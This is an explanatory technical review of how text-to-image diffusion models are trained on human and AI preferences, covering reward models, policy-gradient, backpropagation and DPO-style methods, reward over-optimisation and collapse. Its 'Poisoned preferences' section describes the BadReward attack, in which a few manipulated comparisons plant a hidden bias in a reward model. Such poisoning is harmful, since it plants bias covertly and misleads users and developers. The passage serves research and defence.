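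*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combines its Arena score with scores for whether the image includes what was requested and whether it adds anything unwanted, because the Arena score doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt. Combining them still requires deciding how much each score counts.

### Disagreement and personal taste

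Ma and colleagues trained only on the pairs from their own annotators that had an agreement confidence above 95%. This removes careless labels, and it makes sense when one image has a mangled hand. But it also discards pairs on which careful people have different tastes, so the model learns mostly from easy cases.

Personalised models are designed to retain disagreements between people and relate them to who is choosing. Lamba and colleagues describe PPD, a 2025 method in which a vision-language model turns a few of a user's choices into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. The image generator receives the embedding along with the prompt, so one generator can serve many people, including people who weren't in the training data. A related method, C-DPO, personalises image editing and also uses the choices of users with similar tastes.

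*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personal rewards to real choices from Pick-a-Pic. It uses the 631 people with the most comparisons and holds out 50 pairs from each to test its predictions. Selecting these people is a sensible way to get enough data, but heavy users may have clearer or more unusual tastes than occasional users.

Personalisation addresses the complaint that an average of many people's preferences matches no one's taste. But a model that faithfully learns one person's taste will also learn any taste that person has for images that hurt someone else.

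### Letting AI judge

AI feedback replaces human judges with another model, which saves the most human effort when up to 19 people would otherwise judge each pair of images. Liu and colleagues describe VisionPrefer, a dataset in which GPT-4 Vision made 1.2 million annotations on prompt-following, fidelity, aesthetics and harmlessness, and gave reasons for its judgements. VP-Score, a reward model trained on these labels, agreed with people on 66.3% of ImageReward's test pairs and 79.4% of HPD v2's. HPS v2, which was trained on human choices, agreed on 65.7% and 83.3%.

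At least by these tests, a reward model trained on AI labels can be about as good as one trained on human labels. Lamba and colleagues report a similar result for Diffusion-DPO, where a variant that used AI feedback performed about as well as the version that used human choices.

The main risk of using a single AI judge is that every label carries its biases. Human annotators have biases too, but a group of them won't all share the same ones. Liu and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour an image because of its position in the pair. Repeating the comparison with the images swapped would reveal that bias, but not a consistent preference for, say, glossy skin or Western faces. Collecting more labels from the same judge would only reinforce such a preference.

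AI judges can also influence datasets whose labels come from people. For *HPSv3++*, annotators made about 309,000 comparisons, and the team removed every comparison where both a vision-language model and the older HPSv3 disagreed with the annotator. The paper calls this rule conservative, but it removed about 31% of the labels. Some were surely mistakes, but others may have reflected something that people see and the models miss. The new test set was drawn from the remaining comparisons, so its accuracy figures of 79.1% for aesthetics and 88.1% for following the prompt exclude every case where the annotator disagreed with both models.

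## How is a diffusion model trained towards what people prefer?

A developer who has a reward model can use it in three main ways to make the generator's images score higher. They can train the generator on high-scoring images, make the random draws that led to those images more likely, or pass the reward's gradient back into the generator. A fourth main method trains the generator directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

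### The shared objective

Most of these methods approximate the same goal. In the form that Liu and colleagues give in their survey, it is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,z_0\sim p_\theta}\big[r(c,z_0)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(z_0\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_0\mid c)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the generator's images. The second penalizes the new model for moving away from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over images from the new model, and $\beta$ sets how strong it is. It is included because a reward model has learned from a limited set of images and may give high scores to strange ones.

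The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$p^*(z_0\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_0\mid c)\;e^{\,r(c,z_0)/\beta}$$

$Z(c)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the original model is equally likely to produce two images and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and 148 times as likely with $\beta = 0.2$. An image that the original model could never produce stays impossible. A low reward makes any other image rarer but doesn't rule it out, which matters if nobody should be able to generate that image.

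### Why an image's probability is out of reach

The objective includes $p_\theta(z_0\mid c)$, the probability that the model produces a particular image. A diffusion model can't calculate this probability exactly in practice, because doing so means integrating over the many different sequences of half-denoised arrays that end in that image. A language model can calculate the equivalent for a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

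A single denoising step is much easier. In the usual samplers, the network's output determines a mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a fixed spread $\sigma_t$. The log-probability of that step is therefore

$$\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c) = -\frac{\lVert z_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses this to treat image generation as a series of decisions, following earlier work by Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee. At each step, the diffusion model receives the prompt, the step number and the current array, and its decision is the next, slightly cleaner array. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished image.

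For example, suppose the mean for one number in the array is 0.30, the spread is 0.10 and the sampler draws 0.40. If the image turns out well, training can make that draw more likely by moving the mean towards 0.40, which doesn't require knowing the probability of the whole image.

### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

The earliest of the four approaches doesn't use these individual steps. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate about 27,500 images from 2,700 simple prompts that specified an object count, a colour or a background. Labellers marked 46.5% of the images as good and 48.5% as bad, and skipped the rest. Counting was the hardest category, with 34.4% of images marked good, compared with 70.4% for colours.

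The team trained a reward model to predict these labels, then fine-tuned the generator with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model's images}}\big[-r(c,z_0)\log p_\theta(z_0\mid c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web images}}\big[-\log p_\theta(z_0\mid c)\big]$$

The first part is ordinary training on the model's own images, except that an image with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a reward of 0.1. The second part continues the original training on 625,000 web images so that the model's images still look natural. The usual denoising error replaces $-\log p_\theta$ because the exact probability isn't available.

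This settles the surveys' disagreement about Lee's method. The weight is the reward itself, as Liu and colleagues report. The exponential weights that Lamba and colleagues describe match a later variant that Black and colleagues used for comparison. Wu and colleagues were wrong to classify the method as direct preference optimisation, because it trains a reward model.

Lee's team then compared the new model with the original on 120 prompts, half of them with objects that weren't in the feedback data. Nine people judged each comparison. For half of the samples, at least seven of the nine thought the new model matched the prompt better. The paper reports an improvement of up to 47% in how well images matched their prompts, but slightly worse image quality.

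The method is simple, but *DPOK* points out that it can only imitate good examples from a fixed set generated by the original model, and attributes the method's oversaturated, less realistic pictures to this fixed set. Black and colleagues argue that weighting the true log-likelihood by exponentiated rewards approximately solves the regularised objective, but that this guarantee doesn't carry over to the denoising error, which is only a bound on that likelihood.

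### Policy gradients

Black's team called their own method denoising diffusion policy optimisation, or DDPO. It generates a batch of images with the current model, keeps every intermediate array and scores the finished pictures. It then changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(c,z_0)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)\Big]$$

In the example above, this moves the mean from 0.30 towards 0.40 by an amount proportional to the reward. Every step of a good image gets the same credit, including steps that made it worse. These errors cancel out only when averaged over many images.

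The basic version can use each batch for only one update, because after that the images no longer come from the current model. A second version reuses the batch by multiplying each step's contribution by the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. The estimate becomes unreliable if the two sets of weights differ too much, so DDPO clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. The formula in Liu and colleagues' survey mistakenly divides by the probability under the frozen original model. Black's team divided by the probability under the version that generated the latest batch, which changes every round.

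The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of the rewards were deliberately artificial, one for making the compressed image file smaller and one for making it larger. Captions rarely mention file size, so no prompt can reliably ask for a smaller or larger file. A third reward was the LAION aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings. DDPO beat reward-weighted training on all three, even when reward-weighted training ran for several rounds.

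The same team also trained on prompts about 45 animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes. A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between this description and the prompt. After training, the images matched their prompts much more closely, and the improvement carried over to new animals, everyday objects and even new activities. The original model had never succeeded on some prompts, so training on those alone would have provided no useful signal. Results on these prompts improved because the model learned from the easier ones. Most of the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the prompts didn't ask for that style.

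DDPO has no KL penalty. *DPOK* adds one, which requires getting around the unknown image probability a second time. Its solution is an upper bound: the divergence between two models' finished images is never greater than the sum of the divergences at each step. When both models use the same spread, the divergence at one step is just

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

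This penalty is easy to compute, although it may over-penalise a model that reaches similar pictures through different intermediate steps. In *DPOK*'s tests with Stable Diffusion and ImageReward, policy gradients with this penalty generally beat supervised fine-tuning on both faithfulness and image quality. The tests were small in scale, though. Black and colleagues note that *DPOK* mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, while their own work trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

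### Passing the reward's gradient back

Policy gradients use only the value of the reward score. But ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 are neural networks, so a developer can also calculate how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation can carry this gradient through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights.

Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL, the first such method, alongside ImageReward. ReFL stops denoising at a random step near the end, estimates the clean image in a single prediction, scores that estimate, and backpropagates the gradient through that prediction.

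Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, went further. Their method, DRaFT, scores the finished image and can send the gradient through all 50 sampling steps. This can take a lot of memory, because backpropagation normally needs the network's internal values from every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, report the memory needed for their closely related method, AlignProp. Training Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB, so 50 chained steps would need about 1 TB. Training a LoRA with 800,000 parameters instead of the full 800 million halves this. Gradient checkpointing, which discards most internal values and recalculates them when needed, reduces it to 15 GB but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

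Backpropagating through more steps can make training worse. When Prabhudesai's team used every step, the model collapsed within two passes through the training prompts and produced the same image whatever the prompt. To prevent this, they chose the number of steps at random each time, from 0 to 50. Clark's team found that full backpropagation can produce exploding gradients, and that using only the last step gave the most reward for a given amount of computation. A refinement called DRaFT-LV adds noise to the finished image, denoises it again and averages the gradients, which gets more information from each image for about 10% more computation.

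The two teams disagree about how far back the gradient should go. Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that early denoising steps settle what is in the picture and later ones settle the details, so a method that backpropagates through only the last steps may fail to improve the content. To support this, they switched off their LoRA for different ranges of steps and compared the pictures. But the same weights act at every step, so a gradient from the last step also changes what the model does in the early ones, though less precisely. The best choice probably depends on whether the reward is about style or content. The AlignProp paper wrongly says that DRaFT doesn't backpropagate through the full chain, when the first version that Clark's team describe does.

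DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4 on the LAION aesthetics predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. DRaFT-LV was about twice as fast as ReFL. However, DRaFT requires a differentiable reward. A count from an object detector or a yes-or-no safety verdict gives no gradient, unless someone trains a network to imitate it. Lamba and colleagues describe one method that does this, LaSRO, for generators that need only one or two steps.

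### Training directly on choices

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from language models, removes the reward model. Start with the formula for the best solution, $p^*$, and solve it for the reward:

$$r(c,z_0) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(z_0\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_0\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

So any trained generator implies a reward, which is high for images it produces more often than the original model did. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown $Z(c)$ cancels out. The resulting loss depends only on the generator and the preference data.

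For images, the probabilities in this loss are again intractable. Liu and colleagues describe how Diffusion-DPO works around this. It replaces the probability of an image with the probability of its whole denoising path, then uses a standard inequality to get an upper bound on the loss that needs only one random step at a time. Finally, it adds noise to the image in the ordinary way rather than working out how the model would have arrived at it. Because the steps are Gaussian, the remaining terms become denoising errors.

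Write $e_\theta$ for the current model's squared error in predicting the noise, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the original model's. With $w$ for the preferred image and $l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-k\,\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)$$

The multiplier $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose, after some training, the error on the preferred image is 0.0002 lower than the original model's, the error on the rejected image is 0.0001 higher and $k$ is 2,000. The bracket is then −0.0003, the sigmoid's input is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44.

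The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, as in a Bradley-Terry reward model. It would therefore also be 0.44 if the error on the preferred image rose by 0.0001 and the error on the rejected one rose by 0.0004, even though the model would then be worse at denoising both images.

For each training example, Diffusion-DPO runs two networks on each of two noisy images. Because this takes four network runs and no image generation, the method is practical for large models. Liu and colleagues report that Stability AI applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.

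D3PO, a related method, treats each denoising step as a decision, as DDPO does. According to *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024), D3PO assigns a value to each step instead of only to the final image, and derives a preference loss from the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that step. It takes its noisy arrays from the model's own sampling, whereas Diffusion-DPO adds noise to finished images. D3PO therefore trains on the kind of arrays the model encounters in use, but it requires generating the images first.

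Both methods assume that if people prefer one finished image, every step that led to it was also better. That can't always be true, because an image might have the better composition and still lose over a mangled hand that appeared near the end. Some later variants estimate preferences separately for different stages of denoising.

Li's team developed Diffusion-KTO to train on simpler feedback, using only likes and dislikes for individual images. The method calculates how much more likely the current model is than the original to take a given denoising step, and compares this with a reference point estimated from unrelated examples. It reverses the sign of the difference for disliked images and passes the result through a sigmoid, so examples already far from the reference point have little further effect. The idea comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses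 from a reference point.

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, with 237,530 desirable images and 690,538 undesirable ones. In a user study, people preferred the fine-tuned model's images to those of both the original model and the released Diffusion-DPO model. Automatic scoring also favoured it over Diffusion-DPO, but its win rate was 78.4% with ImageReward and only 51.6% with HPS v2.

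However, the team constructed these likes and dislikes from Pick-a-Pic's comparisons, counting an image as desirable if it had won at least once, even if it had lost several times. The study shows that the method can work without pairs, but doesn't test it on the noisier likes that people leave on websites, which motivated the method.

### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

By 2025, most leading open generators used flow matching, and the policy-gradient methods didn't work on them. A basic flow sampler follows the learned direction $v_\theta$ with no randomness after the start:

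$$z_{t-h} = z_t - h\,v_\theta(z_t,t)$$

Here $h$ is the length of the step. Given $z_t$, there is only one possible next array. In the earlier example, the sampler would always produce 0.30, so training could never test whether 0.40 leads to a better picture. Different starting noise still produces different images, but the sampler makes no random choices along the way that training could reinforce. Calculating the probability ratio for a deterministic sampler also takes a great deal of computation.

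Two papers from May 2025 solved this in much the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add fresh noise at each step and correct for it:

$$z_{t-h} = z_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\epsilon', \qquad \hat\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

The last term is the new randomness. Adding it alone would leave the image too noisy, so the sampler also removes slightly more of the estimated existing noise, $\hat\epsilon$. In theory, with small enough steps, the arrays at every noise level then have the same overall distribution as before. Each step is now a Gaussian draw, so the policy-gradient method works again.

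The paper sets the noise level to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and finds that $a = 0.7$ works well. At this setting, a step of length 0.1 halfway through sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22. With $a = 0.1$, the model explores too little and learns slowly. Training fails when there is far too much noise, because the images degrade badly and every reward is zero.

The other half of the name is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used to train language models. An older method, PPO, usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO generates a group of images for the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

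$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four images of the same prompt get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, so the differences are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Their squares average 3.5, which gives a standard deviation of 1.87. Dividing the differences by 1.87 gives advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the steps that produced the fourth image more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. The third image has no direct effect. The clipped ratio limits the size of each update, as in DDPO, and Flow-GRPO adds a KL penalty.

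Dividing by the group's own standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. Rewards of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.006 would produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, although the first four images are practically equal. *CANDOR* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which makes such differences count for less. Anyone who reimplements the method from the published formula will get a different algorithm.

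Jie Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three tasks. The first covered counting, colours and positions, and its reward came from an object detector. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the image has three, the counting reward is 0.75. The second was rendering text in images, and its reward was the share of correct characters. Only the third task used a preference model, PickScore.

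On GenEval, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, above GPT-4o's 84%. Accuracy at positioning objects rose from 24% to 99%, text accuracy from 59% to 92%, and the average PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. The team used 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 for the final images, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

The 95% overstates how much the model learned, because the training prompts came from GenEval's own templates and the reward came from its own detector, although the team removed duplicates of the test prompts. Other tests give a better idea, and they show that the model clearly learned something general about counting and layout. On 20 kinds of object missing from the training prompts, accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a separate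 test, T2I-CompBench++, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for textures fell slightly.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to diffusion models, flow models and video. All images in a group start from the same noise, so they differ only because of the randomness added during denoising. The team chose this after finding that different starting noise made video training unstable. To save computation, the method trains on a random 60% of the denoising steps.

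DanceGRPO can also combine several rewards. It converts each reward into advantages before adding them up, which stops a reward with a larger scale from dominating. Training FLUX on HPS v2.1 alone reduced its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561, but adding a reward for matching the prompt raised it to 0.687. On 240 prompts, human artists consistently preferred the trained FLUX to the original.

The two papers disagree about the KL penalty. DanceGRPO leaves it out because the team saw little difference. In Flow-GRPO's counting and layout task, the model reached 95% with or without the penalty, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. The papers used different rewards and different models, so both findings could be right. Image quality at least partly affects a preference model's score, but not the score from a detector that only counts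 objects.

### The successors of 2026

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports rapid growth in research on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. Much of this work addresses two weaknesses of the method, which needs a lot of computation to generate so many images and gives every denoising step the same credit. The survey wrongly describes the rise from 63% to 95% as an improvement in text rendering.

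*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. TempFlow-GRPO, which assigns credit according to the stage of denoising, has the highest GenEval score, at 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.95 after 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. AWM matches Flow-GRPO's results on all three tasks while training 8 to 24 times faster, and reaches 95% on text with further training. SuperFlow and GRPO-Guard were evaluated after a fixed number of steps, so their scores reflect efficiency or stability, not how good the model eventually gets.

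These GenEval scores are so close to the maximum that the reduction in training time is the more meaningful result. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) is also about dividing credit between steps. *OP-GRPO* (2026) uses off-policy training, meaning training on images that the current version of the model didn't generate, and reports substantially faster training for images and video.

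Other successors change the source of the reward. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) uses Flow-GRPO with a signal from the generator itself, and *CANDOR* also derives its reward from the model's own denoising, without labels. This saves the expense of human feedback. Such a reward might help a model follow prompts more reliably, but the model can't learn from it that people dislike something, because the reward can only draw on what the generator already learned from its training data.

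### Steering without retraining

A developer can also use the reward model while generating images, without changing the diffusion model's weights. The simplest method is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score. If one image in five is good and the reward model always scores good images above bad ones, keeping the best of 16 will give a good image 97% of the time, but it takes 16 times as much computation as generating one. Lee and colleagues found that selecting images with their reward model significantly improved how well they matched the prompt.

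Reward guidance steers a single image while the sampler is making it. At each step, it changes the predicted noise in the direction that would raise the score:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \lambda\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\, r(c,\hat z_0)$$

Here $\hat z_0$ is the current estimate of the clean image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. Early estimates are blurry, which is a problem because most reward models were trained only on finished images. Clark and colleagues point out that a developer can train the reward model on noisy images instead, but then can't use an existing one. Guidance also requires running the reward model and calculating its gradient at every guided step.

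A third method, DOODL, searches for better starting noise by backpropagating the reward through the whole sampling process. It avoids the blur because it scores the finished image, but it must repeat the search for each prompt and reward. Clark and colleagues describe it as much slower to use than a model already trained on the reward.

Steering makes sense for rare requests, personal tastes or a reward that changes often. For a service that makes millions of images with the same reward, training once is likely to take less compute overall.

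### How the methods compare

The table compares the methods by what a developer would need.

| Method | Feedback it needs | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | Any reward | Generating and scoring a set of images | Learns only from images the model already makes |
| Policy gradients (DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO) | Any reward, including a simple count | Generating many new images throughout training | Noisy updates; early versions unstable at scale |
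| Reward backpropagation (ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp) | A differentiable reward | Memory | Can collapse quickly to similar images |
| Direct preference training (Diffusion-DPO, D3PO, Diffusion-KTO) | Pairs of images, or likes and dislikes | Collecting the preferences | Depends heavily on the quality and range of the data |
| Steering during sampling | Any reward for selection; a differentiable one for guidance | Extra computation for every image | Slower for the user |

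Liu and colleagues group the first three rows together and rate them as compute-intensive, unstable and hard to scale. That rating fits DDPO but is misleading for reward backpropagation, whose main attraction is speed. It's also becoming less true of policy gradients. Xue and colleagues trained on more than 10,000 prompts, compared with Black's 398, though they still used 32 high-end H800 GPUs for FLUX and 8 for Stable Diffusion.

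Xue's team also compared several methods on the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's average HPS v2.1 score was 0.239 before training, 0.241 after an online form of DPO, 0.297 after DDPO, 0.357 after ReFL and 0.365 after DanceGRPO. DanceGRPO scored only slightly higher than ReFL, so its main advantage over ReFL is that it also works with rewards that have no gradient.

The comparison measures each method by the score that training was meant to raise. This favours methods that optimise that score aggressively, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO is nearly useless. In Li's user study, people preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to the original model's, although Diffusion-KTO doesn't optimise an explicit reward model. None of the human evaluations in these papers compares all four families of methods on the same generator, so it remains unclear which one people would prefer.

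## Does a higher reward mean a better or safer image?

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so raising its score eventually stops improving the images. Early in training, the score and image quality usually rise together. Later, the score can keep rising while people would find the images no better, or worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. The images may become distorted or all start to look alike.

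### When the score and the pictures come apart

Asking people to rate images throughout training is expensive, so researchers often use a second reward model in place of human raters. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) used PickScore this way. At first, PickScore rose along with the reward used in training, but with longer training it stalled or fell. The generator had begun adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, because the training reward was higher for pictures of people. It also drifted towards an anime style whenever the prompt didn't ask for realism.

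Other rewards cause different flaws. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as side effects of training on PickScore or HPS. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes generators that cover a picture with huge letters when rewarded for legible text.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tracked eight scores during training. Their generator, Janus-Pro, is not a diffusion model, but they used rewards that are also common in diffusion research. Using HPS as the reward raised HPS and an aesthetics score but made the objects in the pictures less accurate, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Using an object detector as the reward had roughly the opposite effect. Whatever the reward, the pictures contained duplicated limbs, warped objects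 and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong's team assembled 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible defects and the other had none. HPS scored the intact image higher in 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and the LAION aesthetics predictor did so in 42%. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68%, counting ties as half. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A generator can therefore start producing such defects without losing any reward.

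However, the HPS-trained model scored higher than the untrained one on WISE, a separate benchmark, for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Its realism score rose from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding ArtifactReward, the team's own defect detector, raised realism further to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetics score from 0.61 to 0.55.

### Why the pictures become alike

One of Clark and colleagues' models collapsed until it produced essentially one high-reward image. They took this as a sign of flaws in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that collapse is unavoidable when training maximises only the average reward.

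Suppose a reward model gives one picture of a dog 8.1 and another 8.0. A model gets the highest average reward by producing the first picture every time, even though the second scores almost as well. With a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, the optimal model still produces both. If the original model made them equally often, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal model makes the first picture only $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7, times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.01$, it makes the first about 22,000 times as often, so the second almost never appears.

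Both explanations are partly right. A better reward model could penalise errors such as a third arm. But even a model that scored each image perfectly couldn't prevent the images from looking alike, because variety is a property of a set of images.

### Remedies and their evidence

The KL penalty has the strongest theoretical case, but experimental results on how well it works are mixed. In Flow-GRPO's counting task, it preserved most of the image quality without reducing accuracy. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the penalty mainly slowed training, and that at the same reward, images from runs with and without it had similar flaws. That comparison was qualitative, while Flow-GRPO's used a quality score. The penalty therefore probably helps with some rewards, but it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong thing.

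Early stopping is simpler. A developer checks sample images during training and stops before they get worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this doesn't fix the cause of the problem. Early stopping also takes time and judgement, and stopping too soon gives up real improvements.

LoRA scaling, which developers can use with DRaFT, makes the choice after training. A LoRA adds a small update $AB$ to the original weights $W_0$, and the developer multiplies that update by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

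$$W = W_0 + \alpha AB$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the developer gets the fully trained model, and at $\alpha = 0$ the original model. The developer can try other values without further training, whereas changing the strength of a KL penalty requires retraining. However, *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs* reports severe collapse even in models trained with a LoRA, so using a LoRA isn't enough by itself to prevent collapse.

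Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, changed the training algorithm. They argue that judging only the finished image ignores useful information from the denoising steps. Their method, TDPO, trains a small network called a critic to predict the final reward $R$ from each half-denoised image. The reward for a step is the difference between the actual result and that prediction:

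$$\text{step reward} = R(z_0,c) - \hat R(z_t,c)$$

If the finished image scores 7.0 and the critic predicted 6.2 at an early step and 6.9 at a late one, the early step gets 0.8 and the late step gets 0.1. After the images are scored, the method goes back through the denoising steps and updates the generator once per step, rather than combining many steps into one update.

The full version, TDPO-R, also resets the critic's active neurons every ten rounds, which reduced over-optimisation. The team had expected to reset the dormant neurons, the ones that never activate, because earlier research had found that they limit learning, but doing so made over-optimisation worse. The team attributes this to active neurons overfitting to early training examples while dormant ones restrain the critic, though the experiments support the effect more strongly than this explanation.

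The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and evaluated it on others. For the same gain in the training reward, TDPO-R lost less on the other rewards than DDPO, AlignProp or TDPO with a KL penalty. They also compared pictures with aesthetics scores around 7. DDPO's pictures had similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when they showed sharks and fish, and AlignProp's all had the same painting style. TDPO-R's pictures were more varied.

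Lamba and colleagues write that TDPO-R achieved better human-rated outputs, but the evidence is sample pictures and scores from other reward models. They also say the reset neurons are in the reward model, but TDPO-R resets neurons in the critic. A later paper, *Explore or Converge?* (2026), shows images in which TDPO overfits and loses diversity at reward scores similar to those of a newer method. That comparison doesn't include TDPO-R, the version with resets.

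Another common remedy is to add a second reward. The two rewards can correct each other's biases, but they can't fix a defect that neither detects. *Explicit Critic Guidance* found that models trained only to satisfy GenEval's object checks produced bare or missing backgrounds, and that adding HPS restored richer scenes. Hong's team got steadier, more moderate gains by combining HPS with an object detector, but the images were still oversaturated and deformed.

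*NormGuard* also lists several recent attempts to improve the reward itself. RewardDance uses a larger reward model, Pref-GRPO compares images in pairs instead of maximising a score for each one, and RealGen replaces preference scores with detectors intended to reward photorealism.

### Poisoned preferences

The failures so far are accidental, but someone can also corrupt a reward model on purpose. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Alignment Illusion* with an attack called BadReward, in which an attacker adds a small number of manipulated comparisons to a preference dataset. The pictures look normal to annotators, but they train the reward model to favour something the attacker has chosen whenever a certain subject comes up.

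In one test, the unwanted feature was blood in pictures of accidents. A poisoned reward model gave the bloodier picture the higher score in 90% of pairs, compared with 8% for a clean one. After training with a poisoned reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 put blood in 93% of its accident pictures, compared with 5% for a clean model. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned model's scores for prompt match and appeal changed by at most 0.5%, so a routine quality check would probably miss the problem.

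The team reviewed four kinds of defence and found none sufficient:

- Filtering finished images depends on the filter. One called Q16 reduced the share of bloody pictures that got through from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three quarters of all the pictures. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker caught only 8 of 159 bloody ones. Neither filter did much against targets that aren't inherently unsafe, such as making every chief executive bald.
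- Statistical screening of the preference data found fewer than 7% of the poisoned pairs when it was set to flag 1% of clean ones.
- More robust training might reduce the effect, but the team only analysed this option and didn't test it.
- Removing the unwanted concept afterwards requires knowing what it is. The team didn't test this either.

Duan and colleagues therefore call for better auditing tools and for training methods that assume some contributors are hostile. The stealthy version of the attack requires access to the annotation process and knowledge of the network the reward model is built on, so controlling who supplies the images may help more than inspecting them later. The risk now affects many generators, since all five generators in the team's survey that had public technical reports from August 2025 onwards had used preference training.

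### Does ordinary preference training reduce harm?

Preference training makes a harmful image rarer only if the image scores lower than the alternatives. If a nude picture and a clothed one score the same, the ideal solution leaves their relative frequency unchanged. If the nude one scores half a point higher and $\beta$ is 0.2, it becomes about 12 times as frequent relative to the clothed one as it was before training.

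Reward models trained on filtered datasets have little basis for preferring a clothed picture over an unclothed one. Lamba and colleagues similarly caution that general preference training may not prevent bad outputs that the reward doesn't cover.

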